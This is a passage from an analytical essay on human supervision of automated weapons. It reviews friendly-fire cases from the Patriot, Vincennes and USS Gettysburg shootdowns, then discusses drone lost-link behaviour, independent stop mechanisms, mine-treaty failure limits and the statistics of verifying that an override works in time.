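After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select targets but not shoot. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten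 that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

The standby setting worked as an override, holding back all attacks until someone lifted it. But lifting it also approved any attack the computer had waiting. It would have been safer to return the batteries to semi-automatic mode when the launchers came off standby, so that someone had to approve the target as well as the launchers' readiness.

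Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. The pilot had full control of the weapon and still made much the same mistake as the computer.

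The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days and that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, all of them successfully or probably so. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one error per 20,000 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. With so few engagements the 18% figure is rough, but it is closer to what a crew needs to know when the computer proposes an attack. As with the classifier that looked for launchers among ordinary trucks, friends so outnumbered enemies that even rare errors made up a large share of the shots, which is why trusting the system was so dangerous.

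The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley, who led the Army's study of crews after the shootings, is less confident that they could use it. The general who commissioned the study had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people doing it. Before the war, the Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. Instructors drilled them in set procedures and gave them little practice with ambiguous cases. Operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. If a crew cannot judge the system, Hawley considers it fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

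The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong, and teaches crews to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, mainly when events did not follow the script. He would keep the automatic mode, because operators could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he wants hard cases used to teach crews when to trust the system.

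Immediately after the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, withdrew the batteries' permission to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley calls it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, since there is often too little time to obtain such approval. One missed missile can do great harm, as when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error had made the computer's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, which a human veto could not have corrected.

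### USS Gettysburg in 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the first jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

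As on the Vincennes, the captain of an Aegis ship decided to fire, after his crew had misidentified the jets as anti-ship missiles. The equipment that should have revealed the mistake had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for three hours that evening. The system that queries aircraft for an identification code was also faulty, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know this. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

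These beliefs reinforced one another, because an unidentified object flying towards the carrier is probably hostile if the identification system is working and all friendly aircraft are on deck. The Tornado's failure to reply had misled the Patriot crew in the same way. A missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment at both ends works, so a supervisor needs to see whether the identification system is working as well as its result.

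The two shots were about a minute apart, and a warning followed the first. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's legal adviser noticed that a supposed missile had the symbol of a friendly aircraft. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer in charge of its command post, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The War Zone also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. An order to stop within the first minute might have prevented the second shot. Giving that order did not require diagnosing the faulty equipment, although holding fire during a Houthi attack would also have been risky.

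Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. The Navy then found the identification fault on other Aegis ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting the system's deficiencies.

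A larger loss of aircraft, in the Gulf in 2026, may not belong with these cases. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootings to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If they are right, a pilot made the mistake, not a crew supervising an automated defence. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots later said on state television that their own attack had caused the confusion.

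### The gun at Lohatla

Somebody had at least a chance to prevent the shootings of 1988, 2003 and 2024, but there was almost no chance to prevent an accident at a South African army exercise in October 2007. According to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. Even someone who reacted as quickly as the drivers who braked for a stop sign in the takeover studies would have stopped the gun only after it had fired three or four shells.

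A board of inquiry found a mechanical failure, although people had at first wondered whether the gun's software was to blame. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection between the hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

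The board and the police ruled out human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to lack its end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun within a set arc and cut its power if it swings too far. If he was right, end-stops could have stopped the gun in time, when no supervisor could.

### Where the errors came from

| Case | Source of the error | Time available to stop it | Effect of the human role |
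|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | The ship did not fire at a real attack | No wrongful shot to stop | Inaction left the crew unprotected |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misidentified an airliner and misreported its altitude | About four minutes after the captain learned of the aircraft | People introduced the error and approved the attack |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Broad target profile; no identification reply | About one minute before launch | The crew accepted the computer's label |
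| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | False radar track; misunderstood mode | Until some point in the interceptor's flight, according to the Army board | An order to prepare released automatic fire |
| Anti-aircraft gun, 2007 | Broken mechanical part | Two seconds at most | No realistic chance to intervene |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty identification equipment; false belief that all aircraft had landed | About a minute between the first shot and the second | The captain approved both shots, and the cease-fire order came too late |

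Only the South African gun left far too little time to abort. The crews in the Vincennes and Tornado cases had a minute or more, but they lacked a reliable second source of information or the habit of consulting one. Another 30 seconds might have helped them, and by the British board's account it probably would have saved the Tornado. But the adviser on the Vincennes had already ignored correct information for more than 30 seconds.

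Human approval did not reliably make the outcome safer. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, a person had to act before the missiles could launch, and in both cases someone did. This step, which Scharre regards as a fail-safe, offers no protection when the person is mistaken, or when the person and the machine both rely on the aircraft's failure to reply to an identification signal.

### What the accidents cannot show

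These cases were recorded because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Suppose one navy's weapons begin 100 wrongful attacks and its supervisors stop 95 of them, while another navy's weapons begin five and its supervisors stop none. Each navy has five accidents that its supervisors failed to stop, so someone who read only the accident reports could not tell which navy had the better supervisors.

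There is some evidence of successful restraint. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. Hawley mentions anecdotes of Patriot crews nearly shooting friendly aircraft in 1991. The Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet. These cases don't show how many wrongful attacks a person recognized and stopped, and such a stop may be recorded only in a ship's log.

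The records also come almost entirely from the United States and its allies, and from armed forces investigating themselves. *Machine Failing* notes that military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Such boards may therefore find more operator errors than design errors. The Navy removed names and many conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg report.

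These accidents also cannot establish whether a fully automatic system would have been safer. For the Vincennes, the answer depends on rules that somebody would have had to write in advance. For the F/A-18, removing the tactical director would have left a computer that had already reported a missile that did not exist. The cases do show that a trained person with a working stop control is not always enough to prevent a mistaken attack. A single clear failure can show this, but estimating a success rate would require a record of the attacks that people stopped.

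### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the operator of an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

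The tactical director in the F/A-18 shooting fits this description well. The Army had put him in charge of a confusing combination of modes and then considered reprimanding him for not undoing its effects within moments. The Vincennes report also fits, at least in its focus. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the report's 153 pages and none to RCA, which built the system. After the Patriot shootings, researchers on an Army project began by examining operators' alertness and ended by warning against blaming operators too much, because the deeper problems lay in the system's development.

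But officials did not always blame the operators. The Pentagon cleared the Vincennes's captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, although it faulted one officer for not checking what he told the captain. The defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, according to his memorandum to Central Command, released by the US Department of Defense. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, including training, the target profile and the planning of aircraft routes.

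The Gettysburg case involved command failures as well as technical ones. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the ship's weaknesses beforehand. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group.

Wikoff's admission points to the main reply to Elish, which is that responsibility can lie with people higher up. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that commanders should remain answerable for autonomous weapons, as they are for subordinates, as long as they can control the weapons or at least turn them off. On this view, whoever sent a Patriot battery to war without its communications equipment bears more responsibility than the crew that had a minute to decide without it.

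Jensen and Sharp accept that commanders should not answer for aspects of a weapon's design that they cannot control. But many of the causes in these cases were such design features, including the missing altitude indicator on Aegis and the way Patriot handled identification. The officials who bought the systems and the companies that built them would have to answer for those, and command responsibility does not extend that far.

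Their test raises Elish's problem again, this time for commanders. If being able to turn a weapon off is what makes a commander responsible, a switch that works too late could make the commander responsible for attacks that nobody could have stopped, so the test is fair only if the switch works in time.

Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for interventions that make matters worse, unless the decision was justified in the circumstances. That exception matters because a supervisor rarely has proof when deciding whether to stop a weapon. An officer who hears "Stop shooting at us" during a missile attack already has to weigh the risk to the jet against the risk to the carrier, and fear of punishment for a mistaken cease-fire would be another reason to wait.

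## What should the weapon do when its operator cannot reach it?

An order to stop a drone 20 kilometres away usually travels by radio, and the enemy has good reason to block it. If the order doesn't arrive, a supervisor can't stop the drone, even after spotting an error in time. Designers therefore have to decide in advance on the weapon's lost-link behaviour, meaning what it will do when its operator can no longer reach it.

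### How an operator loses contact

Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills and the curve of the Earth block them. Drones descend to attack, so contact often fails in the last seconds of a flight, just when the camera gives the best view of the target.

Jamming drowns the signal in noise and can affect either direction of the link. If it blocks the video, the operator could still stop the attack but cannot see that it is going wrong. If it blocks the commands, the operator may see the error but cannot stop it.

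A cyberattack is harder to recognize than a lost link, because the link may appear to work. An intruder could discard the operator's stop command, or send a false one that disarms a weapon the crew needs. The weapon therefore has to check who sent a message as well as whether one arrived.

Sometimes the crew or a supplier cuts the link. A crew may keep radio silence because transmissions would give away its position. Russian developers had been fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, until SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reported that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on supply lines.

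Jamming also creates the military demand for autonomy. In 2024 a Ukrainian official, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, said that most units' piloted attack drones hit their targets only 30% to 50% of the time, mainly because of jamming. The rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80%. An increase from 40% to 80% would cut the number of drones needed for 20 hits from 50 to 25.

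Autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That estimate includes the benefits of needing less piloting skill and of not needing a stable link, so it overstates what an army would lose just by requiring a stable link.

A drone can resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which preserves the operator's view and the stop command without a radio signal to jam. Cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The drone has to carry its cable, which limits its range. But within that range, an army that gives up its override because of jamming should have to explain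 why a cable would not work.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike on abandoned warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka. Jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. A Ukrainian pilot and his navigator then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. They agreed on a particular building, locked the drone on to it and released it. The drone lost contact as it descended, but it kept adjusting its course and hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

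People chose that target, but they could not have called off the attack if a civilian had walked up to the building in the last few seconds. The farther away the pilot can lock on, the longer this period can last. Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones, could at first fly the last 400 metres by itself, and by summer 2025 it could fly the last 2,000. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, the drone would fly itself for up to 16 seconds with the early version and 80 seconds with the later one. In a field test with a working link, a NORDA pilot repeatedly let the drone dive at a moving car and took back control just before impact. By the end of 2025, the company had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units.

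A drone may also fail to hit the target a human chose. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian developer was still complaining that the cameras on small drones could not recognize targets at 500 metres. Six months later, a Reuters report by Pavlov and Hunder quoted a pilot who said that his drone's software, trained on images of cars and motorcycles, would adjust to a car from two or three kilometres away. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make any decision to strike, but at that distance the software may help determine what exactly the pilot has approved.

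A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have involved no such decision about the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that one of about six drones killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. They believe that someone programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it searched for objects it had been trained to recognize, like propane tanks. The drone that killed the civilians hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

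The evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the civilians. If the investigators are right about the missing antennas, the Russian crew had already given up any chance of an override when it launched the drone. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* notes that an earlier Russian model couldn't be jammed because it neither sent nor received signals. A drone without antennas can't be jammed or recalled for the same reason.

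Such weapons were still unusual in 2026. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew Ukraine's drones to the target by hand and that full autonomy was hardly desirable from a military standpoint. But by the end of July, according to Meduza's summary, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov had said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own.

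### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless renewed

A designer can build the override in two ways. The weapon can continue unless it receives a command to stop, or it can stop unless someone keeps renewing its permission to attack. The operator can stop either weapon while the link works, but if the link fails, the first continues and the second stops once its permission expires.

Suppose a munition searches for targets for 60 minutes and loses contact after 20. In the second design, each permission lasts two minutes.

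| Situation | Continues unless stopped | Stops unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and the operator sees an error | The operator sends a stop command | The operator sends a stop command or lets permission lapse |
| The link fails at minute 20 | The munition can attack for another 40 minutes | It stops by minute 22 |
| The operator is killed or called away | It can still attack | It stops, provided a person has to renew permission |
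| The enemy jams the whole area | The attack goes ahead without supervision | The attack fails |

The third row depends on how the control station works. If the station renews permission automatically, the signal proves only that the equipment is running, and the operator may be asleep. If a person has to press a button every two minutes, they may soon press it as thoughtlessly as they would approve a long run of correct targets.

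The military drawback of the second design is that an enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link. Ordinary interference could also stop many attacks. Suppose the final approach takes 60 seconds, each permission lasts ten seconds, and each renewal has a 90% chance of getting through. The weapon needs five renewals after the initial permission, and the chance that all five arrive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It would therefore abandon about four attacks in ten even without jamming.

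With longer permissions, failed renewals would spoil fewer attacks. If each permission lasted 30 seconds and the station still sent a renewal every ten, the weapon would stop only after three renewals in a row failed. If failures were independent, this would spoil about three attacks in a thousand. But a jammer beside the target makes every renewal fail. At 25 metres a second, a drone with 30 seconds of permission could cross 750 metres of jammed airspace while its operator had no way to stop it.

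The choice is therefore mainly about how long each permission lasts. If a permission covers the whole flight, the second design works like the first, except that it has a time limit. For a munition that searches for targets, a short permission does little harm if the army can send another munition later, but for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, a lapse of even ten seconds could be fatal.

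### What to do after losing contact

A weapon in the air or underwater needs more than an instruction to stop, because it still has to go somewhere. The main options are to hold fire, return, continue only against a target a person has already approved, or self-deactivate, which means becoming harmless without a human command.

| Behaviour | Fixed defence | Drone | Undersea weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
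| Hold fire | Suits guns aimed at people or vehicles; may leave a ship open to missiles | Suits any drone whose operator has not approved a target | Suits the long periods between contacts |
| Return | Does not apply | Suits a reusable drone that can still navigate | Suits an unmanned submarine, but not a mine or torpedo |
| Continue against an approved target | Suits a shot already under way | Suits the last seconds of a dive | Suits a torpedo already running at an identified warship |
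| Self-deactivate | Seldom needed while a crew is nearby | Suits a one-way drone that loses its target or runs out of time | Needed when the mission ends or the weapon goes astray |

When a fixed defence is cut off, it has usually lost contact with a distant headquarters but still has its crew beside it, so control should pass to that crew. The crew may know less than usual, as in 2003, when the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture because its communications equipment had not arrived. A battery in this position therefore needs a narrower target profile. If the weapon has no crew beside it either, automatic fire is defensible only against objects such as incoming shells, in a place where almost nothing else resembles them. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose machine guns detect and track people, leaves out automatic firing because soldiers on both sides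 may wear the same uniform.

A drone that loses contact with its operator before receiving approval should not attack. If it loses contact after approval, it can reasonably continue for a few seconds if its camera is still tracking the same object. If it loses the object, as the Lancet apparently did, it should break off rather than search for another target. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lose communications.

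Approval also becomes less reliable as time passes. Just Security gives the example of a swarm that a brigade sends against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers any tank the swarm finds nearby. If the link is down, the operator cannot decide this, so the safer rule is that approval ends once the formation has scattered.

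A one-way munition may not have enough fuel to return or any way to land, and returning would bring a live warhead back to its own crew. It could instead disarm itself and come down in a place the crew chose before launch.

An undersea weapon is out of contact most of the time, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. If it treated every loss of contact as an emergency, it could never complete a patrol. It can keep navigating but should hold fire until it regains contact. An exception might be a weapon that attacks only one type of enemy submarine, in a closed area and for a limited time. The law of naval warfare already restricts weapons that nobody can control. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

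### Limits that need no operator

Devitt (2023) suggests in *Meaningful Human Command* that when a weapon acts too fast or too slowly for people to supervise it live, they could deliberate before the mission. Commanders would first work with the weapon in simulations and trials, slowed down or sped up to a human pace. They would then write an "advance control directive" setting out what it may do. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write instructions for a time when they can no longer decide.

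The analogy is weaker where other people bear the risk. Patients decide about their own bodies, but a commander's directive affects civilians who had no say in it. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such directives to work. A directive must also consist of limits the weapon can apply by itself. The most practical are timers, boundaries and caps on the number of attacks.

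A timer needs only a clock, so jamming cannot defeat it. When the clock starts matters, because a limit of 60 minutes from launch could leave a munition unsupervised for nearly an hour if contact fails early. A limit of ten minutes from the last contact directly caps both the unsupervised period and the distance the munition can cover, which is at most 17 kilometres at 100 km/h.

An area limit depends on an accurate position, and the jamming that cuts the control link may also cut satellite navigation. If the position error then grew by 5% of the distance flown, the munition could be 500 metres from its estimated position after ten kilometres, and a boundary 300 metres from a village would no longer protect the village. A cautious design would shrink the permitted area as the error grew, and end the mission when no permitted area remained.

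Better navigation can reduce this problem. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that these drones now compare the ground with stored map images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia also carried terrain images. The technology that helps a drone reach a city without a link could also keep a drone out of the city, if its makers wanted that.

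A cap on engagements also works without a link to the operator. A one-way drone can attack only once, and a reusable one could be programmed to attack only once between contacts.

A weapon that relies only on these limits cannot adjust to a surprise, such as a ferry that enters the permitted area and fits the target profile. It therefore needs a more predictable environment than a supervised weapon does.

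### A stop path outside the targeting software

A stop command that reaches the weapon may still fail if the computer that selects targets also has to process the command. If that computer freezes or an intruder takes it over, the same fault can cause a wrongful attack and block the attempt to stop it.

Suppose a software fault causes a wrongful attack on one mission in 1,000, and a separate stop mechanism fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a wrongful attack that cannot be stopped will occur on one mission in 100,000. If the faulty software also handles the stop command, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

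In their Lieber Institute article on commanders' responsibility, Jensen and Sharp argue that states should build command pathways into autonomous weapons so that people can take back control. A dependable pathway needs its own receiver and power supply, and a simple device that can disconnect the weapon's trigger whatever the targeting computer is doing. The Fire Inhibit Switch on Aegis ships is a good model because it disables the launchers without changing the rules in the computer. The timer and the engagement counter should also sit outside the targeting software, so that they work whatever the software is doing.

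A separate path adds weight and expense to drones that armies buy because they are cheap, and an enemy who learned to imitate the command could disarm them. Designers also have to choose what happens if the stop device breaks. If the weapon can fire only while the device is working, a broken wire disarms it. That is acceptable for a drone searching for trucks, but a warship under missile attack might need a second device so that one broken wire does not disable its defence.

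A weapon can remain dangerous after its attack is stopped. A drone that loses power over a city still falls on it. Meduza reported that some of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so a live warhead can remain after the flight ends. The stop device therefore has to disarm the warhead as well as end the search.

### The numbers in mine law

States have already agreed on figures for a weapon that nobody can call off. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, is part of the CCW. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States among its parties. Its technical annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance:

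- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after one month, but no more than ten could still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in at most one case in 100, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. If a hard landing tends to damage both, the back-up must fail less often than that, because the limit applies to the two mechanisms together.

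The back-up is self-deactivation, a term the Protocol uses more narrowly than it is used above. The mine becomes inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. This is a very simple form of independent stop path and needs no command. A drone's battery would serve the same purpose only if the warhead could not explode without it.

The figures also apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand outside marked areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have a looser rule, which requires such mechanisms "to the extent feasible" and gives no percentages. The Protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. It also let states delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years after it came into force.

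The precedent shows that states can write a maximum failure rate into a treaty and require a second mechanism in case the first fails. This is more exact than the general calls for deactivation usually made in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. But the annex regulates how mines are designed and built, and testing is needed to show whether a particular batch meets the figures.

The limits also restrict only how many mines remain dangerous after the periods end, so a mine that meets both can still kill a child on its first day. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines makes no exception for those that destroy themselves. The periods set for mines would be far too long for a drone, which can search a district in an hour, so a comparable rule would have to set a limit in minutes from the last contact with the operator.

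The Protocol does allow hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms, but only in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. Before abandoning the area, the army must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. An army that loses contact with a drone can do neither, so the drone's built-in limits must replace the soldiers and the fence.

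## How could anyone verify that an override works in time?

A laboratory can check a batch of scattered mines against the limits in Amended Protocol II by activating a sample, waiting 30 days and counting how many still work. An override is harder to check because a person is part of it. Inspectors would have to verify that the person, the link and the weapon together will stop a wrongful attack within the abort window, under combat conditions, and often enough.

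Verifying that an override works often enough requires a minimum success rate. The US Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition concerns the designers' intent and sets neither a time limit nor a success rate. A weapon whose supervisors stop 60% of wrongful attacks could arguably meet it as easily as one whose supervisors stop 99%.

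### Why a working stop button is not enough

If an engineer starts an engagement on a test range and the launcher shuts down when they press the stop button, the test shows that the mechanism works on that day, over a clear link, once somebody has decided to press. In the worked example of the misidentified aircraft, the intervention took 35 seconds, and only five of them came after the decision, so a button test would cover a seventh of that time. It would leave out noticing and understanding the error, which is where the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg failed.

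The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour, and how quickly the system responds to the user. It sets no pass mark for either. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that reaction time and accuracy alone may not capture how people perform in complex, changing situations. It also lists remote or delayed human oversight among the factors that make safety harder to establish.

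### What a run of successes can prove

If crews stop all 300 wrongful attacks in a simulated test, their true failure rate could still be above zero. An override that fails once in 500 attempts on average would pass that test more than half the time.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5%, which is called the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures, 300 trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 trials support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

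Even a single failure makes the same claim more expensive:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A test that allows no failures can also reject good equipment. An override with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the maximum allowed, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers therefore have to balance the risk of rejecting a good override against the risk of accepting a bad one.

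The trials also take time. If each realistic trial needs a four-hour watch for the crew's alertness to decline, 300 trials would take 1,200 hours, or 50 days around the clock, and 3,000 trials would take 500 days.

Testing cannot verify far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, the kind of requirement engineers set for flight controls. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. For one program in the paper's data, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

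An override can still be tested despite this result. Butler and Finelli count anything worse than one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability, which tests can measure, and a requirement to stop 99 wrongful attacks in 100 is similarly modest. Their limit on testing applies more to the weapon's own errors, because no test programme can prove that a gun will begin a wrongful attack less than once in ten million hours.

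Their calculations also show that parts that rarely have to act take less time to test. For the same mission requirement, they put the test time at over a million years if the software receives ten inputs a second, but at 16 days if it receives one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A stop command is a rare input. At ten tests a second, an engineer could send 3,000 commands to the stop electronics in five minutes. Operators can't be tested that fast, so they determine how long it takes to test the whole chain.

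Specialists differ on how pessimistic to be about measuring software reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. The disagreement matters little for an override, because even a modest claim, properly supported, would be more than most governments have published.

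### When the parts fail together

An override works only if the operator, the link and the mechanism all work. If the operator succeeds 95% of the time, the link 98% and the mechanism 99%, and they fail independently, the override succeeds 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 92% of the time. About one wrongful attack in 13 would go ahead. A perfect mechanism would raise the override's success rate only to 93%, while an operator who succeeded 98% of the time would raise it to 95%.

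Jamming breaks the assumption of independence, because it can block the stop command and confuse the operator at the same moment. Suppose the enemy jams on one occasion in ten:

| Condition | Operator | Link | Mechanism | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming (90% of occasions) | 97% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Jamming (10% of occasions) | 77% | 80% | 99% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 98% | 99% | 92.5% |

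The three parts have the same averages as before, and the total has hardly changed, but during jamming supervisors stop only 61% of wrongful attacks. Jamming also makes wrongful attacks more likely, since it can hide a friendly aircraft's identification signal. If half of all wrongful attacks happened during jamming, supervisors would stop about 79% overall. A tester who measured each part on a quiet range and multiplied the results would report 96%.

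A backup stop path adds less protection if the same fault can disable both paths, and tests can easily miss such a fault. If a power cut disables both paths in one of every 1,000 attempts to stop a weapon, a test of 300 attempts would probably not reveal the problem.

Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli also show that testing can miss such a link for a very long time. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often,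 a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

Repeated trials with the same people have a similar flaw. Suppose ten crews run 30 trials each, and a tenth of the variation in the results comes from differences between crews. The 300 trials then give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%.

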